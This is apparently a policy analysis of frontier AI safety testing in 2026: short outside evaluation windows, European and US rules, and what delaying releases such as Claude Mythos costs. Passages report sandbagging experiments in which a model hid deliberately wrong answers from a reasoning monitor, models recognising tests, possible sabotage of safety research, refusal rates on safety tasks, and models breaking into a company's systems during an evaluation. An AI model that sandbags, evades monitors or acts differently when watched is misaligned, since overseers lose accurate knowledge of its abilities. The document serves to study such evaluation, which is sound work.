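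Faulty tests also cause delays, and testers find some faults only when they look closely at a strong model's work. When METR reviewed failed runs, it found seven tasks that were unfair or ambiguous. Leaving them out raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, but wasn't told how many there were. Some checkpoints of Astra worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release, because it had configured the test wrongly. AI can help find such errors, but somebody has to think to look for them, and a tight deadline makes that less likely.

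Testers also wait for the company. During its two-week evaluation, METR waited five days for the most critical answers to its checklist. It did not independently verify these answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. Faster tests would not have shortened either wait, but a company could prepare its answers before the testers get access.

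The number of skilled testers is also limited. METR has published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and says it does not have the capacity to cover every notable model. If several companies launch in the same month, more days of access to each model may not help an organisation that can only work on one or two.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing time is of little use if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks, and a model that did so might hide an ability by failing on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR looked for signs of this in the reasoning it had and found none. Its AI monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so the lack of confirmed cases was some evidence that the model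 was not sandbagging, though METR called its evidence weak. METR also relied on the results fitting the trend and agreeing with OpenAI's own tests.

By the time of Astra, reading a model's reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment showed that it could hide an ability, but not that it would do so without being told to.

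UK AISI studied the same problem from outside. It found that Astra could follow restrictions on the content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics without writing down any reasoning. These tests were quick and did not involve long tasks. UK AISI had too little time to finish its agent tests. A few more weeks of testing would have given a clearer answer to the important question of whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

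Lengthening the usual testing window can't answer other questions. METR pointed out in June 2026 that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. It argued that telling these apart takes deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that assessors examine incidents inside the company, how well it monitors its own AI agents, and how much AI is speeding up its research. METR dates its earlier exercises in assessing such risks to February and March 2026 and to August through October. This kind of work can start before a model is finished, so it can take months without delaying a launch.

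## Claude Opus 4.6, 2026: outside tests of a few days against a European guideline of four weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, on 5 February 2026. UK AISI had tested it for signs of misalignment over three working days. METR had spent up to 17 working days on GPT-5 the summer before. The European code of practice of July 2025 treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

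### What outsiders did with the model

UK AISI tested for one danger, that the model might sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It tested an early snapshot and found no sabotage in its simulated tasks, according to Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because a model can't sabotage a task it refuses, Opus 4.6 had more opportunities for sabotage than the two older models.

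The clean result is hard to interpret because Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at telling a test from real use. When UK AISI showed it two conversations, one real and one simulated, it picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models, so a tester who relied on such remarks would underestimate how often it recognised a test. UK AISI also warned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident it would not be caught.

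CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the model on biology and hacking, each over one week (possibly the same week). For hacking, it gave the model hundreds of challenges and had security specialists use it on real tasks. In these tests CAISI found several unknown flaws in real software, which it planned to report to the maintainers. A week was therefore long enough to find something important, at least in a field where success is easy to recognise.

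The two institutes' work also covered Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic did not publish how long that part took. UK AISI may therefore have spent more than three days on the model in total.

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another the following Monday. The model launched 12 days after the first checkpoint arrived, but miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less testing time than that. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, and a model that believes this may behave well only because of the test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and agreed with Anthropic on a statement that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

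The model remarked on being tested often in Apollo's tests but rarely in UK AISI's. The two groups used different tests, and Apollo's scenarios may have looked more artificial to the model. Apollo needed more time to build better scenarios, because running the same ones for another two weeks would probably have produced more such remarks.

### The Claude models before it

Anthropic had already given outside testers little time with its previous models. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch. Stein and colleagues, whom miclchen quotes, say UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week for their evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

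UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on Thursday 13 November. These were probably calendar days, because the eighth working day would have been Monday 24 November, the day of the launch. If so, they included six working days, twice as many as UK AISI spent on the misalignment tests of Opus 4.6. CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5 as well, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

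Three models are too few to establish a trend, and UK AISI may have chosen a narrower question for the last model. Still, all of these outside tests were much shorter than four weeks.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's staff had much longer than the outside testers because they tested several snapshots during training, but they were still short of time. Anthropic disclosed that its teams had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to hide its own abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. That argument is somewhat circular, because the model had helped maintain the tests for such signs. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

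Anthropic saved time on its slowest tests by starting them early. In one biology trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to plan a new kind of biological work, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic ran this trial and expert red-teaming on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It then compared the snapshot with the released model on automated tests and judged that the two had similar dangerous abilities.

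More time would not have solved all of Anthropic's testing problems, because Opus 4.6 had passed nearly all the automated tests used to rule out dangerous levels of ability, so those tests could no longer rule out much. To decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied largely on impressions of its work and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might fail on a future Opus 5.

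Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the release, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. In the report, Anthropic relies partly on outside testing, which it says found no evidence of dangerous goals. Much of the outside testing for this danger was UK AISI's three days of work, since Apollo's work did not count as evidence for or against it.

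### Complaints from testers, 2025 and 2026

Testers had complained about short deadlines before Opus 4.6. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. The eight people also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, which one of them called "reckless".

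The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because OpenAI was still developing that model when outside experts tested it, for at most 40 hours each. METR also had about three weeks to test o3, the model at the centre of the complaints that testers had only days.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The efficiency argument is reasonable for question sets, but not for work that depends on people, such as expert red-teaming.

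It also leaves out a more specific complaint about how OpenAI tests for misuse. OpenAI had promised to run these tests on fine-tuned versions of its models, which might reveal abilities the ordinary versions don't show. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only for older and less capable models. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and discloses its methods. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the released models. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical.

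In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported much the same from testers across the industry. Some had days to test where they used to have weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they could send through it. They used up their allowance before they could run a large test, so they could test for much less time than they had access.

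New hacking tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular test, built on serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a hypothetical test that used 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and giving testers longer access to the model would not reduce that cost.

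Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers get short windows and restricted access because companies let them in voluntarily. A tester who insists on four weeks risks getting no access at all.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, questioned whether the weeks before release are the right time for these tests, arguing that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. A week earlier, news had come out that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety evaluation. If Hobbhahn is right, outside testers should start during training, which would also give them more time without delaying the launch.

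### What the European code asks for

The figure of 20 business days comes from Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The appendix requires companies that sign the code to give their testing teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. How much time is enough depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 business days or more only as an example of an appropriate length, for "most systemic risks" and most testing methods.

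Under this wording, a company could argue that a familiar, automated test needs less time. But the code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, which gives the example more weight. A company that allows three days should have a reason to consider its case unusual.

That appendix covers in-house teams, and Appendix 3.5 applies the same requirement to independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. Anthropic would have had trouble claiming the second exemption where hacking is concerned, because Opus 4.6 solved 93% of one set of hacking tasks on the first attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5.

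miclchen quotes a similar sentence from AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, which calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the European example, which covers most tests of any model that needs a full assessment. A modest upgrade such as Opus 4.6 might not count as substantially novel.

The European code is voluntary, as its lead drafters emphasise in a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the European market, whether or not it signed the code. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The drafters expected the duties to fall on only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned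 that hundreds of models might soon pass that threshold.

The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it doesn't set a number of days for testing. Following the code is one accepted way to show compliance, and companies that haven't signed it must show compliance by other means. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the safety chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe.

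Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, six months after the launch of Opus 4.6. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A short test could count as evidence of an inadequate evaluation, but allowing 19 days instead of 20 would not by itself break the Act.

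California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets no minimum testing time either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply with a three-day outside test, or with none, as long as it reported this accurately.

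### How much later Opus 4.6 would have launched

Suppose UK AISI had started its misalignment tests on the same day as it did, but had spent 20 business days on them, and Anthropic had waited for it to finish. Anthropic has not published the start date. If UK AISI's three days of testing ended just before the launch, they began on Monday 2 February. They may instead have begun on 26 January, when Apollo received its second checkpoint. The table shows both cases, followed by two in which Anthropic hands over an earlier checkpoint. In all four, we assume that the launch comes on the next working day after testing ends and that nothing else delays it.

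| UK AISI begins | 20th business day | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 February | Friday 27 February | Monday 2 March | 25 days |
| Monday 26 January | Friday 20 February | Monday 23 February | 18 days |
| Monday 12 January | Friday 6 February | Monday 9 February | 4 days |
| Thursday 8 January | Wednesday 4 February | Thursday 5 February | None |

If testing had started on the same date, the delay would have been about two and a half to three and a half weeks. That is less than the four weeks of testing because UK AISI already had three working days, and perhaps because some time passed between its tests and the launch. Giving testers a checkpoint on 12 January would have removed most of the delay, and doing so on 8 January would have removed all of it. The code allows this because it does not require the 20 days to begin after training ends.

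It is unclear whether Anthropic had a suitable checkpoint by 8 January. It did have one early enough for its biology trials, in which people worked for days and experts then graded the results. The trials also suggest that an earlier checkpoint can be good enough for testing. UK AISI, which had mainly tested a snapshot, later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model too.

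This carries some risk, because Anthropic found that some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work. UK AISI could have reduced the risk by spending 17 days on an early checkpoint and the last three on the release candidate. That would have given it as much time with a late version as it actually had, without changing the launch date unless those last days of testing revealed something unexpected.

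The testers would also have needed enough staff. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about 18 weeks. At four weeks per model, a team that could test only one at a time would have spent 12 of those weeks on Anthropic's models alone.

### Whether short tests miss dangers

The most direct claim that short tests miss dangers comes from the *Financial Times* investigation. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) repeats the claim. This is weak evidence, because the source is anonymous and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 doesn't give dates for the outside experts' discoveries that could confirm the story. OpenAI was also changing the model and recruiting testers during those months, so the capabilities may have first appeared in a later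 checkpoint, or a new expert may have found them on their first day.

In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts with doctorates used a Claude model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 errors, the group with Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and the group with Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. The groups with more time made fewer errors, even though the four-day group had an older model than the three-day group. Anthropic acknowledged that the different time limits might explain some of the gap. If they do, a short trial makes a model look less dangerous than it is. But there were only three groups, each with a different model, and even the best averaged far more than the 1.8 errors that Anthropic treats as a warning sign.

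The clearest case of a missed weakness in the Opus 4.6 system card involves computer use. In a small pilot, Anthropic let its automated tester give the model a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. The tester got Opus 4.6 to write, in a spreadsheet, detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Some kinds of misuse in this pilot were absent or much rarer in Anthropic's text-only tests. Opus 4.5, on sale since November, gave similar results in the same pilot, so Anthropic had already released a model with this weakness and found it only with a new kind of test. Running the old tests for longer might not have helped, though testers with more time are more likely to try something new.

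Extra time can also change the results very little. In February and March 2026, Anthropic improved its methods for detecting cheating and found more cases in Opus 4.6's results on two tests, one of web search and one of expert knowledge. The corrections lowered the scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Charnock and colleagues' warning about short evaluations fits most of these cases, but none includes both a short and a long test of the same model. UK AISI could make that comparison without delaying a release. It could record its conclusions after three days with a model, keep testing for another 17 days after the release, and publish what it learned from the extra days.

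## Claude Mythos, 2026: what four months of holding back cost

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its staff began using an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic kept all models of its class off general sale until June.

On 7 April, Amodei declared Mythos too powerful for wide release, according to Lungo's *Mythical monster* (2026). In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year. Far more powerful models followed without catastrophe. The case against releasing Mythos was more concrete, because the model was already finding flaws in software that people use every day.

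From April, a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos. Everyone else had to wait for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards against hacking.

Amodei described the commercial harm on 21 October, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that by holding Mythos back, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His claim should be treated with caution because he was defending Anthropic against a critic. But according to a summary by CEO Interviews, he had already said during the hold that withholding Mythos was hurting the company commercially, so he did not invent the claim for the October argument.

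Only people inside the leading companies could know how far ahead Mythos was in February, but it is easier to establish what customers could buy. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and began giving GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted organisations on 26 June. Anthropic's best model was not for sale for most of the time between those two launches.

### What filled the four months

Staff got Mythos six weeks before the announcement of 7 April. Anthropic had run its full set of assessments by then, so testing took at most six weeks of the four months. Anthropic also had to choose partners and arrange their access during those weeks, and it was probably still improving the model, since staff had started with an early version.

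The hold then continued for about two more months while Anthropic built safeguards and its partners used Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems and fix them. In the same interview, Amodei said that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies. Attackers can exploit a flaw until a programmer has written a fix and users have installed it. The hold gave defenders time for both steps before attackers could run the same search.

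The two kinds of work overlapped, so we can't add up their lengths. The safeguards probably determined the June date, since Amodei said that general release came once stronger ones were in place. Companies are very unlikely to have repaired thousands of flaws by then, but Anthropic still released Fable 5. A faster test in February would have brought the release forward only if it had let engineers start on the safeguards sooner.

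The danger delayed the launch by less than four months, because Anthropic would have needed some weeks to test and prepare even a harmless model. If Anthropic could otherwise have launched Mythos on 7 April, when it finished its assessments, the delay was about two months.

The delay may have been shorter still, because Mythos was large and expensive to run and Anthropic had too little computing power. Amodei said the company had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. A launch in April might therefore have come with high prices or tight limits on use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic in several cases. If a chip shortage was one of those considerations for Mythos,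 part of the lost revenue was not a cost of safety.

### Sales without the best model

Anthropic's sales grew quickly during the hold. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by 28 May. That day, Anthropic closed a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion, though the two companies may calculate it differently.

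Anthropic more than tripled its sales and became more valuable than its main rival without selling its best model to the public. Unlike in 2022, it had other products to sell, such as Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, and customers were buying as much as it could supply.

This growth doesn't prove that the hold cost Anthropic no revenue, because sales might have grown faster with Mythos. Events after the hold suggest that customers do care which company has the best model. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.555 billion, but only about 47% in the third, to $16.956 billion. At the second quarter's pace, third-quarter revenue would have reached $28 billion, but nobody could have counted on that, and Amodei himself had said such growth would not continue.

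Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to its rivals'. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, since it came out on 3 September, four weeks before the quarter ended. The suspension that interrupted Fable 5's launch in June also makes the quarters harder to compare. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises another possibility, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is approaching its limit. If Mowshowitz is right, a company can lose billions of dollars of growth within months of falling behind, and keeping its best model off the market could have a similar effect.

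### The price of a month's delay

The best figures for estimating the cost come from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must publish before a share offering. In it, Anthropic warns that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, reports that the company also warned of lost revenue. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings show that the cost is possible but not how large it is.

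Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more useful number, reporting that more than 80% of "last quarter's" revenue came from models less than six months old. This could mean the third quarter, which had ended by the time of the filing, or the second, the latest for which the filing gave full accounts. Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue in a later version of the filing. The calculations below assume that the share was 80% in every quarter of 2026.

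A simple formula gives the revenue that a late launch pushes back:

deferred revenue = daily revenue × share from new models × fraction that the older model would not have earned × days of delay

Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the 92 days of the third quarter, or $185 million a day. At an 80% share, new models brought in $148 million of that each day, or $4.4 billion over 30 days. If older models would have earned 90% of that money during a 30-day delay, the delay defers about $0.44 billion. If they would have earned only half, it defers $2.2 billion.

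Only part of the 80% is lost, because most customers keep paying for the old model until the new one arrives. Suppose a software company spends $100,000 a month on Claude. When a new model comes out, the company moves all its work to that model and raises its monthly spending to $125,000. All $125,000 counts as revenue from the new model, but Anthropic would still have received $100,000 without the launch. The $25,000 it would have missed is 20% of the new total, so the fraction in the formula is 20% for this customer.

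The 80% also covers several models, and a delay may affect only one of them. Opus 4.6, for example, came out on 5 February, so it was less than six months old throughout the second quarter. If the 80% refers to that quarter, most of it must have come from models other than Fable 5, which was on general sale for less than a month.

The 10% and 50% fractions are assumptions. Anthropic could estimate the real fraction from how much customers' spending rises after each launch, but outsiders can't calculate it from the share of revenue that comes from new models. It probably varies a lot between launches. It should be small for a modest upgrade and larger for a model that can do jobs the old one couldn't.

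The table applies the same formula to two other delays: the 25 days that a European-length outside test might have added to the release of Opus 4.6, and the roughly 60 days between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Each calculation uses revenue from the quarter in which the delay began.

| Delay | Daily revenue | Deferred at 10% | Deferred at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 25 days, first quarter | $53 million | $0.11 billion | $0.53 billion |
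| Mythos, 60 days, second quarter | $127 million | $0.61 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Hypothetical launch, 30 days, third quarter | $185 million | $0.44 billion | $2.2 billion |

The Mythos estimate may be too high because computing power was scarce. If Anthropic was already selling nearly everything its chips could produce, Mythos would mostly have replaced sales of other models. The company could still have earned more by charging more for the same computing time.

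Each day of delay also costs more as the company grows. Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October, or $219 million a day. At that rate, a 30-day delay defers between $530 million and $2.6 billion.

### Revenue, profit and lost time

A delay can reduce profit by less than the revenue it defers, because some costs may fall with sales. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If those costs fell in proportion to sales, deferring the $2.2 billion in the 30-day example would leave Anthropic with about $1 billion less for other expenses and profit. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) puts the company's operating profit for the entire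 second quarter at the same amount, $1 billion.

But the costs may not fall, because Anthropic must pay for some of its computing whether it uses it or not (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). If a delay leaves that computing idle, the company loses the revenue and saves almost nothing. It loses less if it can use the computing for older models or research, and in the spring of 2026, with demand ahead of supply, it almost certainly had other uses for it. Anthropic could also afford to wait. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly sell.

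Some of the revenue may also be lost, not just deferred. A customer who couldn't use Mythos in April doesn't use it twice as much in July. The revenue is merely late if the model that replaces Mythos is also delayed by two months. If the replacement arrives on its original date, Mythos has two months less on the market, and Anthropic never earns that money.

Delaying a release costs a company more when AI prices are falling. It can charge the most for a model while nobody else has anything as good, and a hold uses up some of that time. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

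### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that customers wait, but some may switch to a rival and stay there. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one customer of that size for nine months would cost almost as much as the high estimate for a 30-day delay.

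On the other hand, large customers are slow to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into the systems they use to test and release software that it stays in place even when they switch models. It estimates that Claude Code has 54% of business spending on AI coding. The Indian Express reports that by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. The hold fell within that year, so it evidently did not drive away many big customers. The figure does not cover new customers who chose OpenAI in the spring.

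Customers also pay a lot for quality. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Developers appear to use cheap models for bulk work and pay Anthropic for harder tasks. This makes the best model especially valuable while it is on sale, so holding it back is expensive.

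The Mythos hold did not slow Anthropic's own research, because staff had used the model since February. The company could benefit from its best model in research while rivals could not buy it. A delay that also applied to staff could slow research. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the speed-up, according to Tech Trenches and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

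If AI caused all of the speedup, researchers working without any AI for 30 days would do about 16 days' worth of their usual work, a loss of 14 days. In practice, they would go back to the previous model. If that model made them 1.8 times as fast and the new one 1.9 times, they would lose less than two days. So keeping one new model from researchers for a month slows progress much less than METR's figure might suggest, unless the new model is a very large improvement.

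Holding back a model can also bring in money. Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The price investors paid in May suggests they didn't mind the hold, though they were mainly buying into a company whose revenue had tripled in three months. We can't tell how much of that valuation came from trust.

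The hold also changed opinion in Washington. Dean Ball writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that many officials began to take dangerous AI seriously with Mythos. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, seemed to accept that companies could not release such models to the public as soon as they were ready. This made Anthropic's warnings more credible, but officials who believe such warnings may also want a say in when its next model comes out.

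The largest omission is the harm that the hold prevented. Anyone with access to Mythos in April could have used it to look for the same 271 flaws in Firefox, and criminals would have had no reason to report them. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company could face lawsuits over harm its models cause.

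Suppose the hold cost Anthropic $3 billion, the high estimate in the table, and a wave of attacks would have done $100 billion of damage. The hold was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of those attacks by at least three percentage points. Nobody has measured the actual reduction. Most of the damage would have fallen on the owners of the attacked systems rather than on Anthropic, so a hold can be worthwhile for society and still lose the company money.

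### A month compared with the lead

Amodei said that holding back Mythos meant losing some lead over competitors. Estimates of such leads are rough. In November 2026, he called a six-week delay in training the next model "very substantial" and wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that closed models such as Claude are about four months ahead of open ones, Yeni Şafak reports.

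| Lead | Estimated size | Share used up by a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US company over its nearest US rival | A few months (here 3) | About a third |
| Closed models over open ones | About 4 months | About a quarter |
| US models over Chinese ones | 6 to 12 months | About 8 to 17% |

Amodei's figures are upper limits, so the actual lead may be smaller, and a month's delay may use up a larger share of it. His estimate for China therefore does not conflict with Epoch AI's figure of four months, even though several of the best open models are Chinese.

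PitchBook's analysts think leads fade more gradually, with a lead on benchmarks halving every six to 12 months. At that rate, a one-month delay would erase about 6 to 11% of a lead, and a two-month delay about 11 to 21%. The figure looks like a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. It also conflicts with Amodei's view of the US companies, since a three-month lead can't take six months to halve if rivals keep up their pace.

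If Mythos was three months ahead of its nearest rival on 7 April, a two-month hold used up two-thirds of the time in which Anthropic could have sold the best model alone, or a third if the lead was six months. Either fraction would fit Amodei's "significant chunk".

This lead is commercial. Anthropic's lead in technology may not have shrunk at all, because its researchers could build on Mythos during the hold, while competitors had to catch up by their own work. Estimates based on published models can't measure this difference. If every US company held its models for an extra month, the measured gap to open models would shrink by a month, even though no open developer had become faster. If two US rivals both waited a month, neither would gain on the other.

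Rivals that don't delay their own models also limit how long holding one back can protect anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. That was about eight months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos and six months after its partners did. The partners had at most about six months to find and repair flaws before another developer's model could exploit them almost as well. Holding Mythos back until the end of the year would have cost Anthropic several more months of sales and given defenders little extra protection after October.

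## The US government's 30-day review

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington as well as software companies. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model, President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies can let the government examine their strongest models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days for this review before a model goes to selected partners. The public may not get the model until weeks later. News reports usually describe the process instead as a 30-day review before a public launch.

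### What the order provides

The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Officials use the benchmark to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others.

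Hacking ability alone determines whether the order covers a model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tests for both dangers.

Classifying the benchmark helps keep its questions out of training data, where OpenAI suspected ExploitBench's questions had ended up. But developers can't run the test themselves to see whether a model is above the threshold. They have to ask the government, and the order sets no deadline for the answer, so a company may have to wait before its 30 days begin.

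The review period starts when the company gives the government access to a covered model. The company chooses that date by counting back from the day it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. These partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets 30 days as the maximum, so a company that gives the government ten days still complies. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no power to approve or block a launch.

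The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. If a company gives the government access to a model on 1 September, gives its partners access on 1 October, and launches it on 15 October, the public gets the model 44 days after the government did.

The company can release the model when the 30 days end. The order doesn't require officials to report what they found, and it contains no procedure for a model they consider too dangerous. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, permits or "preclearance" (official approval before release).

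However, the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a company can't use it to hold officials to the 30 days. It also leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and officials may use those to stop a launch. Later in June, the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market for a time.

### From 90 days to 30

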